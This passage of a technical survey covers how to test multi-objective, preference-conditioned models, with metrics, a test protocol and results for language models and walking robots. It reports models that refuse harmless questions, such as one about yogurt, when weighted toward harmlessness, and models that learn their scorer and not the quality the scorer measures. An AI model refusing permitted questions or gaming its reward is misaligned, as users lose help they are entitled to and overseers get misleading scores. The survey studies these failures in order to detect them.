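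A perfect correlation in one set-up may not carry over to another. When Karouzos and Aletras trained their adaptation of MOC for helpfulness and harmlessness, between three and six of the ten steps on each objective were reversals, about as many as chance would produce.

### Side effects and falls in walking robots

A setting that changes the right score may also change other behaviour or make the system fail at its main task. In October 2026, *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) measured all three effects on simulated humanoid robots. The robot is rewarded for walking at a target speed and heading, and this task reward has a fixed weight. The user sets the weights for five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness.

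The test raises one style's weight from 5% to 95% in 15 settings while the other four share the rest equally. *Responsiveness* is the average slope of a style's score as its own weight rises. For the score $J_j$ on style $j$ while the weight $\alpha$ on style $k$ rises, the slope is

$$\mathrm{PRR}_{jk}=\frac{1}{14}\sum_{i=1}^{14}\frac{J_j(\alpha_{i+1})-J_j(\alpha_i)}{\alpha_{i+1}-\alpha_i}=\frac{J_j(95\%)-J_j(5\%)}{0.9}$$

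Responsiveness is the case $j=k$. The last step holds because the settings are evenly spaced, so the intermediate terms cancel and only the two ends matter. A style whose score rose, collapsed and recovered could therefore have the same responsiveness as one that rose steadily. *Rank accuracy*, the share of the 105 pairs of settings that are ranked in the right order, also takes the intermediate settings into account. A robot whose behaviour didn't depend on its weights would score about 50%.

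*Cross-effect* is the average absolute slope for the other four styles. *Selectivity* is responsiveness divided by cross-effect. Huang and colleagues also report the task reward and how often the robot falls. They count every score as zero after a fall.

They used these measures to compare four training methods, which combine the objectives in the reward, the advantage (as MAESTRO does), the loss, or the gradients. The gradient method uses PCGrad, which removes the parts of each gradient that conflict with the others. The results are averages over three training runs in the ProtoMotions simulation framework.

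| Measure | Reward | Advantage | Loss | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | **0.316** | 0.109 | 0.103 | 0.104 |
| Responsiveness | **0.454** | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Rank accuracy | **85%** | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| Cross-effect (lower is better) | 0.285 | **0.108** | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| Selectivity | 1.61 | **2.16** | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| Task reward | **0.761** | 0.409 | 0.414 | 0.393 |
| Fall rate | **7.4%** | 8.0% | 7.9% | 8.4% |

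Combining the objectives in the reward gave about twice the responsiveness and nearly twice the task reward, but more than twice the cross-effect. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between range and precision.

Some cross-effect is inevitable, though. When one weight rises, the other four fall, so a robot that follows its weights should show less of the other styles wherever they conflict with the favoured one. The measure includes both these intended losses and accidental ones. A method that barely responds to the weights will also have a low cross-effect.

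Averaging also obscures controls that don't work. When training combined the objectives in the advantage, raising the weight on smoothness had essentially no effect. Responsiveness was only 0.009 for smoothness, with a rank accuracy of 53%, compared with 0.575 for foot clearance. When training combined the objectives in the reward, raising the weight on saving energy changed energy use by only 0.295 but the other styles by 0.441 on average.

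Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, without PCGrad, in a second framework called MimicKit. All three methods had responsiveness between 0.485 and 0.510 and fall rates below 0.4%. The two frameworks define a fall differently, so their fall rates aren't comparable. This time, hypervolume was higher when the objectives were combined later. Only the advantage in selectivity and cross-effect persisted, both in MimicKit and in a variant where the robot had to keep changing direction.

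In a driving simulator with nine objectives, responsiveness was close to zero. It was 0.0263 when training combined the objectives in the advantage, 0.0028 when it combined them in the reward, and 0.0015 when it combined them in the loss. The cars' weighted sums still averaged between 0.586 and 0.634, so nobody could tell from those sums how little the weights affected behaviour.

The robot study also shows how easily hypervolume can mislead. Huang and colleagues argue that a robot that ignored its weights would score about 0.5 on every style, for a hypervolume of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. All four methods score at least three times that, which they take as evidence that the robots respond to their weights. But a robot that ignored its weights and scored 0.8 on every style would have a hypervolume of 0.33, higher than the best method's 0.316. The robots do respond to their weights, but the evidence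 for this is their responsiveness and rank accuracy, not their hypervolume.

### A test protocol

No study has established how much testing is enough. The following plan for a language model is based on what the studies did and how noisy their results are.

1. **Choose the weightings.** With two objectives, use 11, from 0/100 to 100/0 in steps of 10 percentage points, as Lee and colleagues and Karouzos and Aletras did. With more objectives, sweep each one separately over 11 settings, keeping the other weights in fixed proportions, and add 30 to 50 random weightings to cover other combinations.
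2. **Use the same prompts at every weighting, at least 1,000 if possible.** Suppose the score on a given prompt typically changes by 2 points (one standard deviation) between neighbouring settings. Over 1,000 prompts, the average change then has a standard error of 0.06. A span of 1.9 points, like LambdaMix's on Qwen3.5-9B, means about 0.19 per step, which stands out clearly. A span of 0.3 means only 0.03 per step, so most reversals would be noise, and it makes more sense to compare the two ends of the range.
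3. **Train at least five models with different seeds,** or three if training is very expensive, and report all of them. Selecting the best run hides how often training fails.
4. **Run two controls through the same test.** One is a model trained at a fixed 50/50 weighting, which shows how many reversals arise by chance and how good the results can be without any control. The other is the starting model with the weights written in its prompt.
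5. **Report each objective separately.** Give its mean score at every weighting with a margin of error, along with its span, reversals and rank correlation. A single average could hide a control that works backwards, as in Snake.
6. **Report overall quality.** Give the weighted sum delivered at each weighting and point out the lowest. If the report includes hypervolume, state the reference point and how the scores were rescaled.
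7. **Track failures that the weights don't cover.** For a chatbot, these might include false statements, unfinished answers and refusals of innocent questions. They play the same role as the robot's falls, and they should stay rare at every setting.

For two objectives, five models and 1,000 prompts, the main test requires 55,000 responses. That is less than twice the 32,000 that LambdaMix generated in a single training run, so most developers who can train such a model can also afford this test.

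## Finding where control becomes unreliable

A model can score well on the protocol above and still fail its users. The protocol averages scores over many single questions and depends on the scorers being accurate, while a user reads one answer at a time, often in the middle of a long conversation. Researchers have measured some of the resulting failures in preference-conditioned models. For others, such as side effects and control that weakens over a conversation, the evidence comes mostly from ordinary language models and may not apply to preference-conditioned ones.

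### Single answers that move the wrong way

Control can fail on a single prompt, as in the three LambdaMix answers about marketing manipulation that Karouzos and Aletras report. The last column of the table below combines each answer's two scores with equal weights.

| Weight on helpfulness | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Declines and offers ethical strategies | 4.7 | 10.6 | 7.65 |
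| 50% | Explains artificial scarcity, warns against fake timers | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.75 |
| 100% | Explains inflated "original" prices | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.90 |

The main problem is the dip in harmlessness in the middle of the range. The 50/50 answer is worse than the 100% helpful answer on both objectives, so it is the worse choice under any weighting. A user who wanted an even balance would have got a better answer at either end of the range. The dip doesn't show up in the averages. Over 1,354 test prompts, this model's mean harmlessness never rose when the weight on harmlessness fell.

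Training raises average scores but never compares the answers that one prompt gets at different weightings. A small change in the weighting can alter an early word and lead the model to write a different answer. Here the model switched from one marketing trick to another. The scorer may also have contributed. The 100% helpful answer mentioned that ethical marketing relies on transparency, which may have been enough to raise its harmlessness score.

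Karouzos and Aletras report only averages, so it isn't clear how often this happens, but a rough estimate suggests that it's common. With the protocol's figures of a 0.19-point mean change per step and a 2-point standard deviation on a single prompt, only about 54% of answers would move in the right direction at each step. Between the two ends of the range, the mean harmlessness score changes by 1.98 points, so about three quarters of answers would move in the right direction even if the standard deviation were 3 points. A large change in the weights should therefore work on most questions, but a small one would work on only slightly more than half.

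The obvious test is to measure the share of prompts on which each score moves in the requested direction, averaging over several answers per prompt to reduce the effect of chance. Published examples rarely help. He and colleagues print answers from MOC and Rewards-in-Context side by side, but show each prompt at only one weighting. For example, at 84% harmlessness, MOC's answer to a question about caffeine, sugar and colds is "I'm not sure about caffeine, but sugar definitely does," while the Rewards-in-Context answer explains the effect of both. Readers can compare the two methods but can't see whether either answer depends on the weights.

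One remedy is to generate answers at several settings, score them all, and return the one with the highest weighted sum under the user's weights. In the marketing example, this would have replaced the 50/50 answer with the third one. This method multiplies the computation needed for each answer and depends on accurate scores. Another option is to let the user choose between answers. *DIAL* (2026), which describes an adapter for controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, suggests showing users responses at several strengths.

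### Different settings that give the same answers

LambdaMix's rewriting task, which trades off keeping the original wording against removing clues about the writer, has the opposite problem. On Qwen3.6-27B, five of the eleven settings gave exactly the same pair of scores. Almost any change of vocabulary alters the wording score, so those five settings probably produced identical or nearly identical rewrites.

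Karouzos and Aletras suggest that the model was already keeping almost as much of the wording as it could, and that different adapter mixtures may select the same rewrite near that limit. They also had the model always choose the most probable next token, which hides small changes. If a change in the weights lowers the top token's probability from 70% to 60%, the output stays the same. With random sampling, the token would appear in 60% of answers instead of 70%.

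Giving the same answer at different weights can be correct. In the invented hunting example, the best answer was the same for every weight on helpfulness between one third and two thirds. But on the rewriting task, the plateau was avoidable. When Karouzos and Aletras stopped standardizing each reward separately, all eleven settings gave different scores, although the three privacy reversals that standardizing had removed came back.

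Counting distinct results can mislead too. The prompted baseline also produced eleven different pairs of scores on this model, but each objective had five reversals, and one setting beat or matched all the others on both scores. A better test compares the answers from each pair of neighbouring settings, measuring how many prompts get a different answer and then whether the difference is in the intended direction.

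If many answers are identical, the developer can try random sampling first, since it is easiest, and then training without per-objective standardization. If neither helps, the developer can offer fewer settings, so that each one affects the answer.

### Models that have learned the scorer

A model may learn to score well without learning the quality that the score is supposed to measure. Lee and colleagues tested for this by rescoring with unseen reward models. On both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context collapsed.

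The rescoring also exposed a problem with every method. On HH-RLHF, models with most of the weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gives these refusals a good score, while the new one penalizes them. Under the new scorers, results therefore got worse on both objectives over the harmlessness-heavy half of the range. A user who asked for more harmlessness would have got answers that were less helpful and, by the new harmlessness score, no safer.

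The problem didn't appear on BeaverTails, because its questions are harmful and a refusal is usually right. A developer who tested only on dangerous questions would have missed it. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025), which introduced the routed experts, uses a test that could catch it. The test scores how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards, and how often it correctly answers questions that look harmful but aren't.

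Rescoring needs no new responses, so there is little reason to skip it. If the two scorers' results differ, reading the answers with the largest differences should show which scorer is wrong. The developer can then retrain with a better scorer, or add harmless questions on which the scorer gives refusals low scores.

### Model judges and human readers

A second reward model may make the same errors as the first, particularly if both were trained on similar data. A general-purpose language model is a more independent judge. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as a judge in their 2024 comparison of CLP with Rewarded Soups and prompting on 2,000 news articles.

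For each article, Gemini compared summaries written at 80% factuality and, separately, summaries written at 80% summary quality. It made each comparison in both orders, because model judges can favour whichever answer comes first. If the two verdicts disagreed, the comparison counted as inconsistent. A method won the article if it won both comparisons, or won one and the other was inconsistent. By this rule, the attention-layer version of CLP did best.

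The Gemini comparison supports the reward-model results, but it has two weaknesses as a test of control. With the factuality weight at 80%, Gemini judged which summary was more concise, not which was more accurate. The factuality reward tends to favour short summaries, so the test measured a by-product of the objective. The test also compared two methods at the same weighting, so a method could have won by writing the same excellent summary at every setting, without responding to the weights. A more direct test would show the judge two answers from the same model at different weightings and ask which is more factual.

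Much less of the evidence comes from human evaluators. There appears to be no published study in which readers compared a preference-conditioned language model's answers at different weightings and said which was more helpful or less harmful. Karouzos and Aletras used reward models, fixed rules and a model judge. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* relies mainly on reward models, supplemented by GPT-4's judgments. In most of this work, human labelers contributed only the comparisons used to train the reward models.

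A small human study could be useful. Readers would see two answers to the same question, one from each end of the range, without knowing which was which. If they picked the intended answer as more helpful 87% of the time, the rate predicted from LambdaMix's scores on Qwen3.5-9B, 15 or so comparisons would probably be enough to distinguish the result from chance. For the prompted baseline, with a predicted rate of 57%, it would take about 400. Readers disagree about what is helpful, so a real study should use more comparisons, but it would still cost little compared with training.

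### Changes that nobody asked for

Changing the weights may also alter qualities that have no weight. The most detailed measurements of this come from ordinary language models. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had these models rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, novels, and synopses of films and television programmes. They used fixed rules to measure the reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length of the results.

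Each request specified changes to three of the four properties, using words such as "slightly" and "much" to indicate their size. The fourth property was supposed to stay the same. The main test used 64 texts with 32 requests each, or 2,048 requests in total. Chang and colleagues drew the requests evenly from the possible combinations, so rare ones such as "more formal but shorter" appeared as often as common ones.

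They treat each text as a point with one coordinate per property, scaled from 0 to 1. The *steering error* is the distance between the requested point and the result. It has two parts, one along the direction of the requested change and one at right angles to it:

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert},\qquad \text{side effects}=\frac{\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

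The source text is $z_0$, the requested point is $z^*$ and the result is $\hat z$. The error $z^*-\hat z$ has two components, $e_{\parallel}$ along the requested direction and $e_{\perp}$ perpendicular to it.

Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but the model raises both by 0.3. The steering error is 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because difficulty rose a quarter less than requested. The side-effect score is 0.71, because formality rose as much as difficulty did.

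The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median side-effect score of 0.718 and a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking target levels at random. Larger models came closer to the right size of change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B, but side effects barely improved. The side-effect score also counts errors in the proportions of the three requested changes, so not all of it comes from the property that should have stayed the same. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

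The likely cause is that some properties usually go together. Texts that are harder to read also tend to be more formal, and Llama-3.3-70B made texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. Its median error was 0.404 when it was asked to raise or lower both properties and 0.535 when it was asked to raise one and lower the other.

Chang and colleagues found that more detailed prompts reduced miscalibration, but the side effects remained severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest error worked better. With four tries, Llama-3.1-8B beat every larger model's single attempt, but each further doubling of the number of tries lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

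They also used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler task that had one requested change and only two properties, reading difficulty and formality. The table gives mean results on 1,024 requests.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 tries | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
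| Trained to reduce the whole error | **0.119** | **0.294** | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | **0.025** |

Training on the whole error greatly improved the requested change but did not reduce side effects. This comparison is slightly unfair to the trained model, because the original model copied 13.2% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects without doing the task. When the reward covered only the requested change, side effects more than doubled (last two rows). This result matters more for preference-conditioned models, because a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness also contains no reward for brevity, accuracy or anything else a user may want to keep. Only the KL penalty restrains changes to them.

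Chang and colleagues also report that training reduced the gap in side effects between requests that follow the usual correlation and requests that go against it. The gap shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mainly because side effects increased from 0.216 to 0.322 on the easier requests, which follow the correlation, and hardly changed on the harder ones.

Other studies find side effects when they steer a model by editing its internal activity. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering improved Llama-3.1-8B's moral judgement, as intended, by up to 21.2%. Two of the editing methods also made the model more biased and increased one kind of hallucination while reducing another.

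*DIAL* gives an example in which overall compliance stayed stable while compliance with some kinds of instructions fell. Its adapter strengthens an instruction that is also in the prompt. As the strength rose from 0.5 to 2 on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, overall compliance stayed near 84%. Compliance with instructions about the whole response, such as its length or format, rose from 84.6% to 88.3%, while compliance with instructions about particular words or places in the response fell from 82.0% to 77.6%. Success at putting a given word in a given position fell from 87% to 50%.

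To find such effects in a preference-conditioned model, a developer has to measure qualities that the weights leave out. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes tests that could be a starting point. They compare the steered model with the original on fluency, language understanding, general knowledge, maths, instruction-following and safety, at each strength of steering. With a preference-conditioned model, the developer would instead run the tests with the weights at both ends of their range and in the middle. If a quality suffers, the developer can add it to the reward with a fixed weight, as in the walking robots' task reward, and train again.

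### Long prompts, long conversations and new wording

Lee and colleagues suggest that long questions weaken the effect of weights written in the prompt, and that MAESTRO's training counters this. They use this to explain why MAESTRO's lead over other methods was widest on BeaverTails, whose prompts are longer than those of HH-RLHF. But they didn't vary prompt length, and the two datasets also differ in how dangerous the questions are, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

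A model may follow the user's trade-off weights less reliably as a conversation gets longer, since ordinary models show a similar decline with stated preferences. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) measured how well models follow preferences that a user stated earlier, with contexts from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Performance fell clearly as the context grew. For contexts of the same length, it was lower when unrelated conversations came between the stated preference and the final question. Repeating the trade-off weights just before each new question might therefore help.

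Control can also fail simply because the instruction is no longer in the model's input. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026), a model followed a style instruction well until about the 36th turn of a conversation, then stopped following it completely. The conversation had exceeded its limit of 8,000 tokens, and the software had deleted the oldest text, including the instruction. Repeating the instruction at every turn prevented this but used 40% of the available space, which then ran out at turn 23. Building the style into the model's parameters used no space and kept the style in more than 98% of answers. Software that never deletes the instruction would also prevent the sudden failure.

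A user's control may stop fading at some point in a long conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model's word predictions move away from those of a reference model that stays on task. In long rewriting tasks and simulated conversations with users, this drift tended to level off, and interventions during the conversation could reduce it. If a model's adherence to preference weights follows the same pattern, the user might keep some control throughout, though less than at the start.

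Methods such as LambdaMix put the objective weights in the model's parameters, so they can't be lost from the context. *DIAL* also acts on every token. It reports an advantage over a single written instruction across several turns, but its control still weakened over ten turns. Training on longer contexts reduced this weakening. However, *DIAL* controls one instruction at a time, and none of these studies tested weights over several objectives. Nobody seems to have measured whether a 70/30 setting has the same effect on the twentieth answer as on the first.

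There is even less evidence about wording. Wang and colleagues note that prompting is sensitive to how the weights appear in the text, and MAESTRO covered less of the range without its descriptions of the objectives. Both findings concern the format used in training. There appears to be no published test of whether a model trained on "Be 70% helpful, 30% harmless" responds in the same way to "0.7 helpful", to the two objectives in reverse order, or to "mostly helpful".

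A developer can check whether control holds by measuring the span of the mean scores with short and long prompts, at the first, fifth and twentieth turns, and with several wordings of the same weights. If the span shrinks by half at the twentieth turn, users have lost half of their control. Wording problems are easy to fix because the application can take the numbers from a slider and write them in exactly the format used in training.

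## Checking coverage of new weightings and more objectives

Users won't keep to the settings that a developer used in training. Someone may ask for a 37/63 weighting when training used only multiples of 10, want a quality that training left out, or want to balance five qualities at once. The evidence that models can handle new weightings is fairly good. It is thin for new objectives and mostly indirect for large numbers of objectives.

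### Weightings between the trained ones

He and colleagues trained MOC on 11 weightings for each pair of objectives, from 0/100 to 100/0 in steps of 10 percentage points. They then ran the model at four sets of random whole-number percentages. Their reported correlations are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests each set had five weightings. The table compares MOC with Rewards-in-Context across the four sets.

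| Objectives | Measure | MOC | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume | 17.0 to 19.7 | 16.3 to 16.7 |
| | Kendall's $\tau$ | 1.0 in every set | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume | 13.3 to 15.6 | 9.3 to 10.4 |
| | Kendall's $\tau$ | 1.0 in every set | 0.6 to 1.0 |

MOC put the results in the right order in all eight cases. That would almost never happen by chance, so the model clearly responds to weightings that were not on its training list.

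The hypervolumes are harder to interpret. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop, but they warn against comparing these figures with their main results, because random weightings miss parts of the front. Missing parts would lower the hypervolume, yet for humour and helpfulness it is higher than the 14.2 in the main test, probably because the reference point was further away this time. A more direct check would be to see whether scores at, say, 35/65 fall between those at 30/70 and 40/60.

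This was also an easy test, since every new weighting was within 5 percentage points of a trained one. He and colleagues describe it as interpolation and point out that every valid weighting lies between trained ones once training includes both extremes. The number format was new, though, because weights had one decimal place in the training prompts and two in the test prompts.

A harder test would leave a whole range of weightings out of training, such as everything from 35/65 to 65/35, and evaluate the model within that range. LambdaMix's training came closest to this, but LambdaMix averages adapters, which helps it with intermediate weightings in a way that a prompted model can't use.

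MAESTRO and Panacea draw training weightings from a continuous range, so nearly every test weighting is one that didn't appear in training. The risk is that training draws few weightings from some part of that range. If it rarely draws any near the ends, a request for 100/0 is close to extrapolation. Huang and colleagues leave to future work how their walking robots would handle weightings outside the training distribution and weights that change over time.

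### Changing the objectives in the prompt

MAESTRO's prompt names and describes the objectives, so a user can test the model on other objectives by replacing them in the prompt. Lee and colleagues trained a model to trade harmlessness against helpfulness and tested it on humour against helpfulness. They also trained on humour against helpfulness and tested on harmlessness against helpfulness. In each test, they changed only the text before the question. For comparison, they gave the same prompts to the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

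The trained model covered most of a front on the new pair of objectives, and its range was four to five times as wide as the starting model's. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow a stated preference rather than a rule tied to its training objectives.

The two pairs are very similar, though. Both include helpfulness, with the same description, so a model that followed only the "% helpful" figure and ignored the other objective would still change its answers, and those changes could easily affect the other score. Helpful answers are meant to be thorough and humorous ones brief, so a model that has learned to write less when helpfulness gets less weight may score higher on humour even if it ignores the humour weighting. In the other direction, a short, casual reply to a dangerous question gives away less dangerous detail.

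A simple control would replace the second objective with a meaningless word. If the range stayed the same, the model would be responding only to the helpfulness figure. A better test would use two pairs of objectives with none in common. This requires at least four objectives, because any two pairs drawn from three share one.

The starting model, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, was also a weak baseline because it barely changed its answers when the prompt changed. Newer models follow written preferences better, so the same training might add less to them. I expect a developer with a current model could get some of this transfer from a good prompt alone.

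Methods that put the weights in the parameters can't take on a new objective this way, because they have no adapter or pattern for it. The routed experts in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* partly avoid this problem. If a specialist model already exists for the new objective, the method subtracts the starting model's parameters from the specialist's and compresses the difference into an adapter. Only the small routers then need training, though Lee and colleagues note that each objective still needs its own earlier training run.

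### How quickly the weightings multiply

If each weight moves in steps of $1/k$, the number of possible weightings for $M$ objectives is

$$N=\binom{k+M-1}{M-1}$$

With steps of 10 percentage points, $k$ is 10, which gives 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten.

Training a separate model for each of the 1,001 weightings would take about 9,300 GPU hours at the rate Lee and colleagues measured for MORLHF, or more than a year on one GPU. Avoiding this is the main attraction of a single model when there are many objectives. But the developer still has to test that model, and running 1,000 prompts at each of the 1,001 weightings requires about a million responses. Sweeping each objective over 11 settings and adding 50 random weightings reduces the number of weightings to 105. Most combinations then go untested, so a good result is evidence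 about typical settings but provides little evidence about the worst one.

### Tests with three objectives

Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together and tested it at 13 weightings, including the three extremes. MAESTRO covered a wider region than Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups or Rewards-in-Context. The comparison doesn't include separately trained models, so it doesn't measure how much quality the model lost by covering all three objectives at once.

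The best evidence on control is MOC's test on the same three objectives, where its correlations averaged 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. He et al. found that all three of MOC's correlations were statistically significant and none of Rewards-in-Context's were. Because several weightings gave an objective the same weight, even a perfect ordering would have scored only about 0.95.

The figures of 1.00 with two objectives and 0.66 with three come from different calculations, so the fall between them does not by itself show a loss of control. Measuring any loss would require applying the three-objective calculation to both models.

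Zhong and colleagues added conciseness to helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward that rises as responses get shorter. Across 21 weightings, Panacea had a hypervolume of 17,097, compared with 13,519 for merged specialists, and an average weighted sum of 9.19, compared with 5.37. Most of the merged models' results were clustered in one corner of the objective space. With three summarisation rewards, Wang and colleagues also found that conditioned models beat merged ones at intermediate weightings, though specialists did better at the extremes.

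### Tests with four to ten objectives

Panacea has the largest test on a language model. Zhong and colleagues chose ten styles: humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer a set of instructions in each style, then trained Panacea to imitate the answers, with the weights setting how much each style counted. The table compares Panacea with merged specialists, and higher is better on both measures.

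| Objectives | Weightings tested | Hypervolume: Panacea | Merged | Weighted score: Panacea | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.42 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.38 | 0.14 | −0.43 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.42 | −0.66 |
| 10 | 715 | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.66 |

Zhong and colleagues emphasise that Panacea's hypervolume advantage grows with the number of objectives and reaches an order of magnitude at ten. Most of that growth occurs because hypervolume multiplies across objectives. A model that is 28% better on each of ten objectives has a hypervolume about 12 times as large. The ratios at three and five objectives correspond to improvements of about 20% and 33% on each objective. The gap in weighted score also rises and then falls, from 0.16 at three objectives to 0.24 at five and 0.19 at ten.

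Encouragingly, Panacea's own weighted score barely falls when the number of objectives rises from three to ten. But the ten-objective test set weights in steps of 25 percentage points, so none of its 715 weightings combined more than four of the ten styles. The scores measure how well the model predicts sample answers in each style, and nobody checked whether its own answers became more formal or more humorous when a user asked for that. The reported measures also don't show whether each style followed its own weight.

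He and colleagues tested MOC with six objectives in a game called Fruit Tree. The agent goes left or right at each of six levels and ends at one of 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. Over five training runs, MOC averaged a hypervolume of 15,606, compared with 5,742 for an agent trained on a weighted sum. This shows that MOC reached a better spread of fruits, but not that users got the nutrients they asked for. Choosing among 64 fixed outcomes is also much simpler than writing text.

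The other tests from 2026 add little evidence about language models. MATO handled four preferences, but always with equal weights. The 14 objectives and 200 weightings in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* are totals across seven tasks. Outside language models, Huang and colleagues got clear responses from simulated walking robots with five adjustable styles.

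### Why one model might be enough

Wang and colleagues point out that the set of best policies may grow exponentially with the number of objectives. For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, one with the higher weighted sum on one side of a boundary between weightings and the other with the higher sum on the other side. A model has to answer many prompts, and the best overall policy changes whenever the weights cross any prompt's boundary.

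With two objectives, the weightings form a line and each boundary is a point on it. A thousand prompts can therefore divide the line into at most 1,001 pieces, each with its own best policy. With three objectives, the weightings fill a triangle and the boundaries are lines that cross one another. In general, $n$ boundaries create at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\binom{n}{i}$$

regions. For 1,000 prompts, that is 500,501 policies with three objectives, about 167 million with four and about 42 billion with five.

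A single model doesn't need to store 42 billion policies separately, as a library would have to, which would be impossible. If it could estimate the rewards of both answers to each prompt, it could choose correctly at any weighting by comparing their weighted sums, which takes 1,000 comparisons per weighting. The task is therefore much easier than learning 42 billion separate policies, provided the model learns something like this rule. Wang and colleagues say only that one language model "may" be able to approximate the whole set.

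Zhong and colleagues prove a stronger statement, that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front for almost every weighting. The proof assumes that a single set of trained parameters can reach the highest possible weighted sum at every weighting. It also assumes that, at any given weighting, the model can represent every possible probability distribution over responses. The model could then mix any two behaviours at random, which removes the dents in the front that weighted sums can't reach. If the model fell below the highest possible weighted sum over any sizeable range of weightings, its average score could still rise, so training would not have reached the maximum.

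They call these assumptions easy to satisfy. I don't think the first is easy to satisfy, because it assumes most of what a developer wants to know. A small adapter on a frozen model also can't represent every distribution. The theorem shows that the training goal is right for a model with unlimited capacity and perfect training.

Lee and colleagues replace the first assumption with something measurable. Suppose one model comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable score at every weighting:

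$$J_w(\pi_{\theta})\;\ge\;\max_{\theta'}J_w(\pi_{\theta'})-\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } w$$

The model is then also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result under whichever distribution of weightings is least favourable. A developer can't calculate $\varepsilon$ exactly, but if a separately trained model scores 0.3 higher at some weighting, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.3. With two objectives, MAESTRO matched or beat separate models, so this test showed no loss in performance from sharing one model across weightings. It doesn't show whether the same holds for five or ten objectives.

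Some researchers expect a single model to fail as the number of objectives grows. Lee and colleagues cite C-MORL, a 2025 method that trains a population of policies because its developers think conditioning one policy on preferences scales poorly with more preferences and more complex environments. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* likewise argues that one model "can excel at only a limited set of preferences", and assigns different parts of the preference range to separate small modules. Lee and colleagues reply that a language model can already turn a written preference into a change in behaviour, which a game-playing agent has to learn from scratch. That seems right for familiar qualities such as formality, but less obviously so for small differences among ten percentages.

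### Signs of limited capacity

A model with too little capacity would probably give similar answers at different weightings, because one compromise is easier to represent than many distinct behaviours. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters using CLP. When only the last layer had separate parameters, the results clustered in one small region, but they spread out in versions with more adjustable parameters. They attribute the clustering to the limited range of behaviours that the last layer can represent. Prompting may have collapsed on their smallest model for a similar reason.

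Too little training looks much like too little adapter capacity, so it makes sense to train for longer before trying a larger adapter. If only the larger adapter helps, capacity was probably the limit.

Developers can also check coverage by adding objectives one at a time. Suppose a developer has a good model for helpfulness and harmlessness and trains a new one that also covers humour. With the weight on humour at zero, the new model should do as well as the old one on helpfulness and harmlessness. If it does worse, adding humour has hurt performance on the first two objectives, and the developer can try more training or more parameters to see which closes the gap. Both models should have the same KL penalty, since the penalty also lowers scores.

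### Leaving some objectives without a weight

A developer can avoid part of the problem by making fewer objectives adjustable. If two qualities usually rise together, one weight could control both. Going from five weights to three reduces the grid from 1,001 weightings to 66.

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) tested whether measurements taken before training can identify such pairs. The measurements worked well for conciseness and helpfulness, which ranked responses in opposite orders in 77% of comparisons. After training with MODPO, the model gave more concise answers at low weights and more helpful ones at high weights, as predicted.

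On three pairs of objectives from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, every trained model scored below the starting model on the second objective, at every weighting. This happened even though the starting model's scores on the two objectives were highly correlated (0.81 to 0.88). MODPO trains a separate model for each weighting, so sharing one model across weightings can't explain the losses. A high correlation before training is a reason to try combining two objectives under one weight, but the developer should still measure both separately afterwards.

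## Obtaining weights from users and limiting their range

A preference-conditioned model needs numerical weights, but few people think about an answer in percentages. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to imply. A developer can still ask users for the weights, or estimate them from users' words, choices or questions. Either way, the developer must also decide what range of weights to allow, because the model is less safe if users can set the weight on harmlessness to zero.

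### Numbers and words

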